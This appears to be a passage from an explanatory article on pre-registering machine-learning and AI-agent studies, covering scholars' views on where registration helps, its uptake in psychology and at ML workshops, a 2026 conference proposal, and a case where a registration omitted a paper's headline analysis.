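Besançon and colleagues think registration is likely to be valuable for controlled experiments and performance benchmarks, but are less sure about design studies and theory papers. Hofman and colleagues expect it to help most where new data are hard to obtain. They argue that when a model is in use and new data arrive every day, its developers will probably find out eventually if it performs worse than the test suggested. Although the chatbot company gets new conversations every day, it shouldn't rely on this, because experts have to read them before anyone knows whether the rate of harm has fallen, and users may follow the bad advice in the meantime.

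### Adoption by conferences and journals

In psychology, pre-registration spread within a few years. According to Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2021), the AsPredicted site received a few dozen registrations a month in late 2015 and well over a thousand a month in 2020. Consumer psychology lagged well behind psychology as a whole in adopting it.

Machine-learning researchers first tried pre-registration at workshops, including one at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2019 and two at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021. The NeurIPS workshops used "pre-registration" to mean registered reports, which Hofman and colleagues consider harder to organise than ordinary registration because they need qualified reviewers. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no language-processing journal that offered registered reports. In 2023, Søgaard and colleagues wrote that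 the 2019 and 2021 workshops did not seem to have changed practice yet.

Vaccaro published her proposal at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. She wants conferences and journals to encourage or require registration for experiments with AI agents, or at least to ask authors whether they registered a study and, if not, why. She also wants reviewers to ask how many configurations the authors tried, and funders to consider making registration a condition of their grants. The conference accepted the paper, but that doesn't mean it has adopted these recommendations.

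If pre-registration were required, someone would also need to compare the registration with the finished paper. In *the preregistration halo*, Collins discusses a paper on research methods and replicability whose authors stated that they had registered all their confirmatory tests, replications and analyses. The registration didn't mention the analysis behind the claim in the paper's title, and the reviewers apparently hadn't checked.
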